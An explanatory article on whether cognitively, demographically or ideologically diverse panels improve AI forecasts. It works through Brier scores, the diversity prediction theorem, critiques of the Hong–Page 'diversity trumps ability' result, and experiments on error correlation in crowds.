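# Recruiting cognitively and ideologically diverse panels for AI forecasting

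## What problem is a diverse panel meant to solve?

AI forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach particular capabilities and how they will affect economies and societies. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if someone has measured it, so organisers often ask a panel, a group of people who each estimate a date, a quantity or a probability. The organisers then combine the answers into a single figure, the panel forecast, usually by taking the mean or median.

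A common worry about AI forecasting panels is that their members are too much alike. If they have read the same papers and trained in the same departments, they may all make the same mistakes, and combining their answers will not correct them. One proposed remedy is to recruit people who think differently, such as economists, historians of technology, sceptics of machine learning and experts from outside the West.

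Suppose that in August 2025 an organiser asks ten people how likely it is that, by the end of 2026, some AI system will solve more than half the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. All ten have read the same few analyses of AI progress. They answer 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 35 per cent. The mean and median are both 20 per cent, and nobody thinks the event is more likely than not.

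When ten people lean the same way, the strength of that evidence depends on how they formed their views. Suppose each person answers only yes or no and is right 70 per cent of the time on questions of this sort. If the ten reach their answers independently, ten matching answers should move someone who began undecided to odds of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1, that the shared answer is correct. If all ten copied one analysis that is itself right 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as if only one person had copied it. Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes, and one cannot tell where from the answers alone.

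The same thing happens with published documents. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction and global catastrophe, Cremer and Kemp (2021) discuss the philosopher Toby Ord's judgment that AI is the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. They trace his probability estimate to a survey of machine-learning researchers and find his policy recommendations repeated in a report he co-wrote for British policymakers. An official who reads the survey, Ord's book and the report is therefore getting fewer than three independent judgments.

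### Random error and shared bias

The two ways in which a panel can go wrong are easier to see with a quantity than with a probability. Let the same ten people guess the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026, and let their guesses run from 24 to 36 per cent, with an average of 30. The real score had already reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Measured against that figure, each person's error has two parts:

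forecast − outcome = shared bias + random error

The member who said 36 missed by −58 points, which is a shared bias of −64 plus a random error of +6. The member who said 24 missed by −70, with the same shared bias and a random error of −6. Random error comes from things particular to one person on one occasion, such as an arithmetic slip or an article no other member read. Averaging reduces this error. When the random errors are independent, the typical size of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so ten forecasters cut it to about a third and a hundred cut it to a tenth. This is the usual explanation of the "wisdom of the crowd", and Lin et al. (2026) give it in *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* with the condition that the crowd must be diverse and independent for idiosyncratic errors to cancel. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias,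 which would still be −64 with ten thousand forecasters of the same kind.

A run of misses in one direction is better evidence of bias than a single miss, because one event may surprise everyone regardless of how they think. Todd describes such a run over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people selected for unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), the general public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above every group's average, but AI reached 53 per cent a year early.

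Todd's account of his own mistake shows how careful forecasters can share a bias. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was a reasonable compromise, but anyone else who made it from the same chart would have missed in the same direction.

The review has limits as evidence. Todd chose the questions, and several concern benchmarks that tend to rise together, so the misses are not independent. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by this date, so any bias they had was about capabilities and revenue rather than AI in general.

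### Combining and scoring the answers

The choice between mean and median matters more for a mixed panel than for a uniform one. If someone who says 95 per cent replaces the member who said 35 in the earlier example of ten probabilities, the mean rises from 20 to 26 per cent, but the median stays at 20. An organiser who recruits a dissenter and then reports the median may therefore publish the same number the panel would have given without that person.

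To judge the panel's forecast, the organiser needs to measure collective error, the distance between that forecast and what happened. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a running comparison of forecasts by people and by AI models, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly. If someone believes that an event has probability p and reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

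By Todd's figures, the answer to the FrontierMath question was yes. The original panel's forecast of 20 per cent therefore gets a Brier score of (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have got. The ten members' individual scores average 0.646, so combining their forecasts improved the score by only 0.006. That improvement equals the variance of the ten forecasts, which was small because the members agreed so closely.

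If the organiser used the mean, the panel with the dissenter did better, scoring (0.26 − 1)², or about 0.55. But if AI progress had stalled and the answer had been no, the original panel would have scored 0.04 and the panel with the dissenter about 0.07. Adding the dissenter increased the spread, meaning how far the members' forecasts lie from one another, by the same amount in both cases, but the forecast was better in the first case and worse in the second. Counting disagreements therefore can't show whether a mixed panel reduced its collective error or only widened its spread. Measuring the error requires waiting for outcomes or using questions that already have them.

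### Who sits on a panel, and how members can differ

Work on AI forecasting often draws on two kinds of panel member, superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters earned the name in tournaments with mostly geopolitical questions. Domain experts are recruited for their professional knowledge of the subject. For AI, they are usually machine-learning researchers, and sometimes economists or policy specialists. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people from the two groups answered the same questions.

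AI experts and superforecasters each have a known weakness. In the 2020 workshop paper *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone object that the experts in the best-known AI surveys had no experience of quantitative forecasting and received no training before they answered. Superforecasters have that experience, but in other subjects. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues cite Dan Gardner and the forecasting-tournament researcher Philip Tetlock, who suggest that geopolitical forecasting reaches its limit at roughly five years. Many questions about AI concern a more distant future.

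"Diversity" can mean at least four things. Cognitive diversity is difference in the information, models and methods people use to reach a judgment. Demographic diversity is difference in traits such as nationality, gender, age and ethnicity. Disciplinary diversity is difference in professional training. Ideological diversity is difference in political outlook, or in general convictions about technology and its risks.

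Only cognitive diversity directly affects shared bias, because errors come from the information and reasoning behind a forecast. The other three kinds of diversity are at best ways of getting cognitive diversity, and any of them can fail. An economist from Lagos and an economist from Boston may use the same growth model. A supporter and an opponent of strict AI regulation may extend the same chart of computing power and arrive at the same year. Conversely, two engineers of the same age, sex and nationality will forecast differently if one extrapolates benchmark scores while the other keeps a list of tasks that AI systems still fail. Cognitive diversity is hard for organisers to recruit for, since a CV shows nationality and discipline but seldom shows how a person reasons about an unfamiliar question.

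The forecasts that Todd reviewed suggest that mixed backgrounds may not be enough to make forecasters' errors cancel out. AI researchers, superforecasters and the general public differ a good deal in training, but they all erred in the same direction, by different amounts. Only the leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction, and their error was small. Adding them to a panel would have helped over this period, but few organisers would have thought of it as a correction for bias, given how much those leaders stand to gain from optimism.

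### Proposals for broader panels on AI

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted varied experts to help identify early-warning signs of transformative AI, rather than to predict a date. Transformative AI means AI with large effects on society that would be hard to reverse. In their method, experts first name the milestones on the way to some advanced capability. Small groups then draw causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from one milestone to another that depends on it. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the warning signs, or "canaries", because progress on them should make progress possible on many others.

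For milestones towards human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone wanted each working group to have as much variation in expertise as possible, drawing on specialists in machine learning and computer science together with cognitive scientists, philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and experts on animal cognition. They also wanted organisers to match questions to each person's expertise, so that machine-learning researchers would describe the limits of the methods they use and psychologists would describe human capacities that machines lack. Their own trial was narrower. They interviewed 25 experts, including 14 from machine learning or computer science, three from philosophy, two from cognitive psychology and one from animal cognition, and drew the causal graph themselves. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), their journal article on the same method, adds a role for the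 public. It argues that people affected by AI should have a say in how it is governed, and that early warnings would give them time to contribute.

In 2026, Lin et al. made a closely related proposal for causal research in general rather than AI forecasting. They would build a causal graph from a crowd of experts who each hold partial and noisy beliefs about how the variables are related. Some of the experts could be AI agents.

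Cremer and Kemp asked for more change, across the whole field of existential risk studies. They describe the field as clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, dependent on a few very rich donors, and dominated at its highest levels by analytic moral philosophers. They call it homogeneous to varying degrees in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and professional background. They want it to bring in thinkers with different values and beliefs, flatten its institutions and avoid conflicts of interest. They also want surveys of citizens, and deliberative assemblies to examine the field's policy recommendations before ordinary citizens approve them.

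Cremer and Kemp argue, on democratic grounds, that people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. They also argue that diversity improves accuracy. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued from theory and computer simulation that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually better. From this and later work by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Cremer and Kemp infer that a cognitively diverse field would make more accurate predictions about how extinction might come about and how to prevent it.

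There is less material on how to choose a panel. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, treats a best guess averaged from experts as insufficient. Its list of unsolved difficulties starts with how to select the experts and includes how much weight to give each opinion.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mainly wanted better evidence about methods. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions anonymously over repeated rounds and see a summary of the group's answers, to set priorities for research on AI forecasting. The researchers invited 32 people, chiefly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. Twelve of those then rated research questions and methods from 1 to 5. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress had the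 highest mean importance rating, 4.62. Among the methods, setting a "red team" to attack a forecast averaged 3.8, Delphi 3.69 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Between five and eight people rated each method, so the order means little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who accepted may differ from those who declined, and that practitioners seem over-represented in the panel. One experiment they recommended was to run a Delphi study with doctoral students in AI, using questions already open on the forecasting site Metaculus, and compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts.

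## What does the arithmetic of averaging say about diversity?

When the ten FrontierMath forecasters averaged their answers, their Brier score improved by exactly the variance of the ten forecasts. The same relation holds for any set of numerical forecasts, as long as the organiser combines them by taking the mean:

collective error = average individual error − spread

Each error here is a squared distance from the outcome. The spread is the variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. Page calls this equation the diversity prediction theorem in the lecture slides *Leveraging Diversity*. Machine-learning researchers know it as the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

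The proof is short. Call a member's forecast sᵢ, the mean of all the forecasts c, and the outcome θ. The member's error splits into two parts:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives:

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging over all the members removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves the average individual error on the left, and the spread plus the collective error on the right. Subtracting the spread from both sides gives the theorem.

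Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the members, and it can be much smaller. In 1907 Francis Galton published an analysis of a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a fair in Plymouth. By Page's figures, the average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4. The squared error of the mean was therefore 0.6, which means it missed by less than a pound when a typical guess missed by about 54.

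### What happens when a panel adds a member

Suppose three people forecast an AI system's score on a test. Their forecasts are 30, 35 and 40, and the actual score is 60. The table shows the result for these three, and then with a fourth person added.

| Forecasts | Mean | Average individual error | Spread | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 35, 40 | 35 | 641.7 | 16.7 | 625 |
| 30, 35, 40, 15 | 30 | 987.5 | 87.5 | 900 |
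| 30, 35, 40, 80 | 46.25 | 581.3 | 392.2 | 189.1 |
| 30, 35, 40, 100 | 51.25 | 881.3 | 804.7 | 76.6 |

Adding someone who estimates 15 or 80 increases the spread, but only the person who estimates 80 makes the panel more accurate. Someone who estimates 100 helps even more, although an organiser recruiting purely on individual accuracy would have rejected them for missing by 40 points, more than any of the original three.

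As with the dissenter on the FrontierMath panel, the effect depends on the outcome. If the score had been 20, the person at 15 would have improved the panel forecast and the person at 100 would have made it much worse.

### Why the equation doesn't show that diversity reduces error

In the equation, increasing the spread by one unit lowers the collective error by one unit only if the average individual error stays the same. The same forecasts determine both the spread and the average individual error, so changing one usually changes the other. Adding the person at 15 increased the panel's spread by 71 and its average individual error by 346, so its collective error rose by 275.

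*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I*, a post on a philosophy blog, states a narrower claim that does follow from the arithmetic. If two panels have the same average individual error, the one with the greater spread has the more accurate mean. Krogh and Vedelsby attached the same condition to their advice that networks should disagree. They tried to meet it by training five networks on 200 examples of a simple function, withholding a different 40 from each. They hoped this would increase disagreement by more than it increased individual error. On average over 12 runs, the group did no better than when every network had all the examples. In other set-ups, withholding examples helped in some cases but not in others.

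Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that reducing the average individual error far enough must reduce the collective error, because the collective error can never exceed the average. Increasing the spread doesn't guarantee a reduction. In Romaniega's example with two forecasters, the spread more than triples and the collective error grows more than fortyfold. Page accepts the point in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that choosing the group with the largest diversity makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

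The spread is still useful, because an organiser can calculate it before the outcome is known. The collective error can't be negative, so the average individual error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore means that some members are badly wrong, although it doesn't identify them. Members who agree closely may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for their networks. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which the networks disagreed most and looked up its true answer. The networks learned faster this way than with randomly chosen examples. A panel organiser could use the same method to choose questions for further research.

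### Spread and error in real forecasts

If the equation can't settle whether more varied panels are more accurate, we can check past forecasts. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, did this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists for quarterly forecasts. They took forecasts of US nominal GDP from 1968 to 2019, with about 200 sets at each of three forecast ranges, averaging 37 economists per set. They compared the spread of each set with the error of its mean, scaling both to make different years comparable.

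Collective error tended to be larger when the forecasts were more spread out. The rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. If disagreement were a sign of accuracy, these correlations would have been negative.

Some quarters are harder to predict than others, and a hard quarter increases both disagreement and error, so these results don't show that disagreement makes forecasts worse. Reia and Fontanari also replaced the economists with simulated ideal forecasters, whose guesses scattered evenly around the true value with the same spread as the real forecasts. The correlations were even higher, between 0.37 and 0.44. The finding is therefore good evidence against treating spread as a sign of accuracy, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if the survey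 recruited a different mix of economists.

Comparing groups on a single question removes differences in difficulty. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked students at the University of São Paulo to guess the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. They drew thousands of random groups from each set of guesses. Depending on group size, the correlation between spread and error ranged from −0.005 to 0.07 for the sweets and from −0.11 to 0.28 for the paper strip. Spread was almost useless for predicting which group was more accurate. However, all the groups came from the same pool of students, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of bringing in people who think differently.

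The jar also shows how a shared bias limits a large group's accuracy. It held 636 sweets, and the students' mean guess was 531, about 16.5 per cent too low. Groups of five had the best chance, 14 per cent, of averaging within 5 per cent of the true number. Larger groups did worse because their means tended to be closer to 531.

The economists also shared some of their error. Across 8,650 sets of forecasts for ten economic indicators, Reia and Fontanari found that the mean beat every individual in only 1.7 per cent of cases and beat most individuals in 67 per cent. For the simulated forecasters, those figures were 16 per cent and almost 100 per cent. In 85 per cent of the real cases, the mean's error was larger than expected from independent, unbiased forecasters with the same spread. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the economists were biased. But an unexpected recession would push everyone's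 error in one direction that year and produce the same pattern, even if the economists were right on average over the decades.

### Other scoring rules, and the median

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* proves that the equation holds for squared error and the other measures in a family known as Bregman divergences, and for no others. Each of these measures is defined by a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere. The error of a forecast is the height of the curve at the forecast above the straight line that touches the curve at the outcome. If the curve is x², this height is the squared error.

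Absolute error, the number of points by which a forecast misses, does not belong to this family. The forecasters who said 30, 35 and 40 missed by 30, 25 and 20 points, an average of 25. Their mean also missed by 25, so averaging did not reduce the error even though they disagreed.

The equation can also fail when forecasts are combined by a method other than the mean. In the panel of 30, 35, 40 and 80, the median is 37.5, and its squared error is about 506. Subtracting the spread from the average individual error gives 189, which is the squared error of the mean. The median's error can even be larger than the average individual error. If two people say 0, a third says 60 and the outcome is 60, the median has a squared error of 3,600, while the average individual error is 2,400.

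In practice the mean and the median may be about equally accurate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that the mean was off by an average of 20 per cent of the true value and the median by 19 per cent.

Some other ways of combining forecasts have their own version of the equation. One is the logarithmic opinion pool, which averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. *Combining Predictors* pairs this method with Kullback–Leibler divergence, an error measure closely related to the logarithmic scoring rule. An organiser who uses the theorem therefore has to match the scoring rule to the method of combination.

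### How many independent forecasters is a panel worth?

The diversity prediction theorem describes a single question whose outcome is known. Someone planning a panel needs to know what error to expect over many questions. Page gives a formula for this:

expected collective error = B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

B is the members' average bias and n is the number of members. V is the variance of each member's errors across questions, averaged over members. It differs from the spread between members on one question. C is the covariance between two members' errors, averaged over all pairs, and is positive when members tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions.

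The formula comes from squaring the average of n errors, which produces n² products. Of these, n are a member's error times itself, which give V/n, and the other n(n − 1) are one member's error times another's, which give the term with C. Adding more people of the same kind shrinks V/n towards zero, but B stays the same and the term with C approaches C. A mixed panel can help because opposite biases can cancel in B and less similar errors reduce C.

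Suppose nobody is biased, everyone's errors have the same variance V, and every pair of members has the same error correlation r. The covariance is then rV, and the expected collective error is V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m forecasters with independent errors it would be V/m. Setting these equal shows how many independent forecasters the panel is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 members and a correlation of 0.5, m is 100/50.5, or about 1.98, so the panel would do slightly worse than two people with independent errors. With ten members, m is already about 1.8. Adding more people can never raise m above 1/r, which is 2 here.

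If the panel instead has two camps of 50, with errors still correlated at 0.5 within each camp but uncorrelated between them, it is worth about 3.9 independent forecasters, almost twice as many as before. If the correlation between the camps is 0.4, it is worth only about 2.2. Two camps can therefore disagree strongly and still add almost nothing to each other's accuracy if the same events surprise both.

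The relative size of the camps also matters. With 90 people in one camp, 10 in the other and no correlation between the camps, the panel is equivalent to only 2.4 independent forecasters, because the smaller camp has little influence on the mean. Averaging each camp separately and then weighting the two averages equally raises this to about 3.8, so weighting every person equally loses most of what a few outsiders could contribute.

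These sums assume that the outsiders are as accurate as everyone else. Suppose instead that there are two equally sized camps with no correlation between their errors, but one camp's errors are typically twice as large, which makes their variance four times as large. If all members are weighted equally, this panel is worth about 1.6 of the more accurate forecasters. A panel of 100 people from the more accurate camp would be worth 2, so in this case the outsiders' larger errors outweigh the benefit of their independence.

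The spread can't show whether errors are correlated. For example, a panel of 100 unbiased people has an expected spread of 9.9 if each person's errors have a variance of 100 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.9. Another panel of 100 unbiased people has the same expected spread if the variance is 10 and the errors are uncorrelated. But the expected collective error is 90.1 for the first panel and 0.1 for the second. An organiser would need a record of past errors to tell the panels apart, and could also use it to choose members.

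### Does diversity trump ability?

The slogan "diversity trumps ability" comes from a different mathematical result, a theorem Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 about groups that search for the best solution to a problem. As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes the model, one member works on a solution until stuck, another then tries to improve it, and the group stops when nobody can find anything better.

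The theorem needs several assumptions, some of which its critics had to make explicit:

- Everyone agrees on how good each solution is. No two solutions are equally good, and one is the best.
- No member ever makes a solution worse, and nobody gains anything from a second attempt.
- Each member working alone gets stuck somewhere short of the best solution, from at least one starting point.
- Whenever the group is short of the best solution, at least one of the available problem solvers can move on from there.
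- One solver has a better average result than all the others.
- The organiser can draw as many copies of each solver as needed.

Under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group almost surely outperforms a same-sized group of the best individuals from a large draw.

In a small example adapted from Romaniega, four designs, A, B, C and D, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, but she is stuck at B. Ben can improve B to C, but he is stuck at A and C. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann reaches a value of 3/4 and Ben 11/16, so Ann is the better solver. Starting from A, two copies of Ann stop at B, but Ann and Ben together reach D because Ben can take over at B and Ann at C.

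In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, an article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem was false as published and becomes trivial once corrected. The original version allowed two solutions to be equally good, so solvers could move back and forth between them without ever improving. Forbidding such ties fixes this, but then the result is little more than a restatement of the assumptions.

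To show this, Thompson imagines choosing among six solvers by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver will come up far more than 50 times, so the "best 50" are all copies of that solver. By assumption, those copies do no better than a single copy, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore shows that all six solvers together beat the best one alone, which is a different problem from an employer's choice of 20 out of 1,000 applicants.

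Romaniega answers several defenses of the theorem. Page wrote that his book already required that some solvers could improve on any solution short of the best, which would rule out Thompson's counterexample. Romaniega replies that the condition printed in the book doesn't require this, and that adding it makes the theorem still more trivial. Daniel Kuehn argued that a simple rule for breaking ties would be enough. But such a rule only chooses between the two equal solutions, and Thompson's solvers would still never reach the best one. Hong and Page had described the identical best solvers as a by-product of a simplified version, and said that in the general version they are merely similar. Romaniega objects that the general version assumes this similarity too.

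Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by changing the assumptions. Members can now disagree and reach deadlock. The theorem compares a less varied group, in which no member ever makes a solution worse, with a more varied group, in which one member makes one particular solution worse. The less varied group always finds the best solution, while the more varied one sometimes gets stuck. Romaniega presents the theorem only to show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions, not to describe real groups.

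Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation, in which ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840. Each solver looked for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a ring, using its own list of three step lengths. Thompson reproduced the result, but noted that the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Groups she chose for maximum diversity also did worse than the median random group, so she attributed the result to randomness. Daniel Singer rejected that explanation in a 2019 reply, *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*.

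The critics have the stronger argument about the theorem, which assumes nearly everything of interest that it concludes. The idea behind the simulation, that the best individual searchers may use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, holds up better. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, a later modelling study, finds that random groups tend to be more varied in their methods than groups of experts when the problem has many false peaks and there are many possible ways to search. This claim applies to particular kinds of problem and can be tested.

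### Searching is different from averaging

Even without flaws, Hong and Page's theorem wouldn't apply to a panel forecast. In their model a bad suggestion does no harm, because everyone can see that it is worse and the group keeps the solution it already has. A panel that takes the mean can't screen out bad forecasts this way. The person who said 15 moved the panel forecast away from the outcome, and nobody could have known this at the time. Cremer and Kemp relied partly on Hong and Page's work, and Landemore has built an argument for democracy on it, but neither the theorem nor the simulation supports a claim about the accuracy of averaged predictions.

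Earlier research doesn't fit the slogan well either. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* opens with a review in which diversity has mattered more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability has tended to matter more when they solve difficult technical problems. Hong and Page modelled the search for solutions, where the review's case for diversity is weaker.

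Before averaging their forecasts, panel members search for relevant data, past cases and mistakes in one another's reasoning. If one of them knows that a benchmark's answers have leaked into AI systems' training data, the others can check this and change their forecasts. Hong and Page's model fits this kind of search reasonably well, since one person's useful discovery helps everybody and a useless one does little harm. It fits less well when members disagree about something they can't check, such as whether the current pace of AI progress will last another five years.

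## Do differences in background or politics make people's errors less alike?

An organiser may recruit people of different nationalities, genders, ages or politics to get different errors, but this works only if people who differ in these ways also make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on short tasks with checkable answers, such as guessing a vote share or dating a historical event. In some experiments, the members never communicated and the researchers averaged their answers. In others, members talked or read one another's views before answering, so the mix of people could change what each member believed as well as which errors cancelled out.

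### When a demographic mix helps

*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (De Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) identifies three conditions for a small, socially mixed crowd to outperform a uniform one. Social group membership must predict people's judgments, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates must "bracket" the truth, or fall on opposite sides of it.

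An invented example shows why these conditions matter. Supporters of two rival teams guess how many points one team will score. Within each camp, guesses scatter around the camp's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. In any crowd of eight, this scatter adds 10²/8, or 12.5, to the expected squared error of the mean. The rest comes from bias, and a crowd with four people from each camp has the average of the two camps' biases.

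| Average miss of camps A and B | Error of eight from A | Error of eight from B | Error of four from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.5 and −2.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| +1 and −1 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| +7.5 and +12.5 | 68.75 | 168.75 | 112.5 |
| −2 and +10 | 16.5 | 112.5 | 28.5 |

When the camps miss by 2.5 points in opposite directions, they differ by half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium effect. Mixing then removes a third of the error, compared with 7 per cent when they miss by only 1 point each way. If both camps guess too high, the mixed crowd lands between them and does worse than eight people from the better camp. The mixed crowd beats both uniform crowds only when the camps miss in opposite directions and the larger bias is less than three times the smaller.

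De Oliveira and Nisbett ran seven survey studies and concluded that real judgment tasks rarely meet the conditions under which diversity makes crowds much more accurate. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018), participants completed nine tasks, including predicting the points in a football game between rivals, predicting votes for presidential candidates and rating two dozen books. The researchers formed each crowd by averaging the answers of eight randomly chosen people, who did not interact. Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate than uniform ones, but typically by a very small margin. One might expect loyalty to bias predictions about football and elections, so a poor choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the small margin.

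Most people expect a larger benefit. The same two psychologists asked people which kind of crowd would be more accurate, and reported the answers in a conference poster, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*. For political predictions, 58 per cent chose the politically mixed crowd, and 18 per cent correctly said the two crowds would do about equally well. At a music festival, 84 per cent of those asked thought a crowd of men and women would best predict attendance at a concert.

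The participants also guessed how each social group had answered, and they overestimated how much the groups differed. De Oliveira and Nisbett then built crowds from these guesses as if they were real answers. For Ted Cruz's share of the vote in the Ohio primary, the imagined mixed crowds missed by 28.87 points and the uniform crowds by 28.85. Mixing helped only for the concert, where it cut the error from 8.39 to 6.37. For politics, people expected mixing to help even though the differences they imagined did not make the crowds more accurate.

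### Measuring error correlation directly

A mixed crowd might still be useful if its members make errors on different questions. *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making* (2024) reports an average error correlation of 0.178 among men judging fake news and 0.220 among women, although women were more accurate individually. In mixed groups, the correlation was roughly the average of the component groups' correlations. The researchers had hoped it would be lower than in either group alone.

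With these correlations, a crowd of any size is worth at most about 5.6 independent members if it is all men, 4.5 if it is all women and 5 if it is evenly mixed. These figures are only a rough guide, since the women were more accurate than the men. By these figures, someone choosing a crowd for independence alone would have picked only men, contrary to the usual argument for demographic diversity.

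In a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Baars analysed the estimates of 162 people and selected samples that were diverse in one demographic characteristic at a time. Error correlations were not significantly lower in the diverse samples than in the homogeneous ones. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result agrees with de Oliveira and Nisbett's larger body of evidence.

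However, Meir Barneron of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that genetically diverse groups made more accurate collective judgments than genetically similar ones, according to *Research demonstrates genetically diverse crowds are wiser* (2024). Even if other researchers confirm this, an organiser has no practical way to recruit for genetic diversity.

*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes a more relevant experiment, in which Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in South East Asia and North America to ethnically mixed or uniform groups, which then traded in an artificial property market. Everyone had all the information needed to value the properties. Group members sat together briefly beforehand, then communicated only by trading. Traders in mixed groups were more likely to price the properties accurately, and their markets were less prone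 to bubbles. One explanation is that people trust others who resemble them too readily and so copy their mistakes.

This is good evidence that a group's composition can affect how people respond to one another, but it doesn't show that people of different ethnicities start out with different errors. It's also unclear whether the result applies to a panel forecast, because a market price isn't an average of traders' beliefs. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of traders on the prediction market Kalshi, gives this as the reason findings about averaged crowds don't transfer to markets. For the same reason, it's risky to apply findings about markets to averaged crowds.

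### Changing the method instead of the people

If demographic traits are a weak way to get cognitive diversity, an organiser could try to produce it directly by telling people how to think. Keck and Tang (2020) did this in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*. They randomly assigned participants, who never interacted, to three conditions. One group had to follow their intuition and answer within a few seconds, another had unlimited time and instructions to reason carefully and ignore their first impressions, and a control group had unlimited time and no instructions about method. Keck and Tang then drew thousands of random crowds from the answers, including crowds that were half intuitive and half analytical.

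The experiment had three tasks. In the first, 152 people gave the dates of 40 historical events. In the second, 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup. In the third, 3,695 people each estimated one person's weight from a photograph. The table shows the error of the largest crowds the researchers formed for each task. For the football task, the error is a version of the Brier score that covers three possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2.

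| Task | Analytical | Intuitive | Control | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical dates (years) | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Football matches (Brier score) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Body weight (pounds) | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

Crowds split evenly between analytical and intuitive people did best on all three tasks. For the historical dates, the average error correlation was 0.18 between two analytical people, 0.07 between two intuitive people, and −0.03 between an analytical and an intuitive person. For football, where Keck and Tang measured errors against bookmakers' odds, the corresponding correlations were 0.79, 0.83 and 0.41. Keck and Tang assigned the methods at random, so the method must have caused the difference.

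In the body-weight task, intuitive individuals were about 8 pounds less accurate than analytical ones, but including them still made the crowd more accurate because their errors were different. Keck and Tang warn that this wouldn't work for every task. On a problem that needs formal logic, for instance, intuitive answers might be so poor that adding them would make the crowd less accurate.

Larger crowds gained more from mixing two methods. When people estimated historical dates, the half-and-half crowd's error was smaller than the analytical crowd's by about 8 years with two people and 35 years with 48. Most of the error that remains in a large crowd is shared by its members, and a second method can reduce that shared error.

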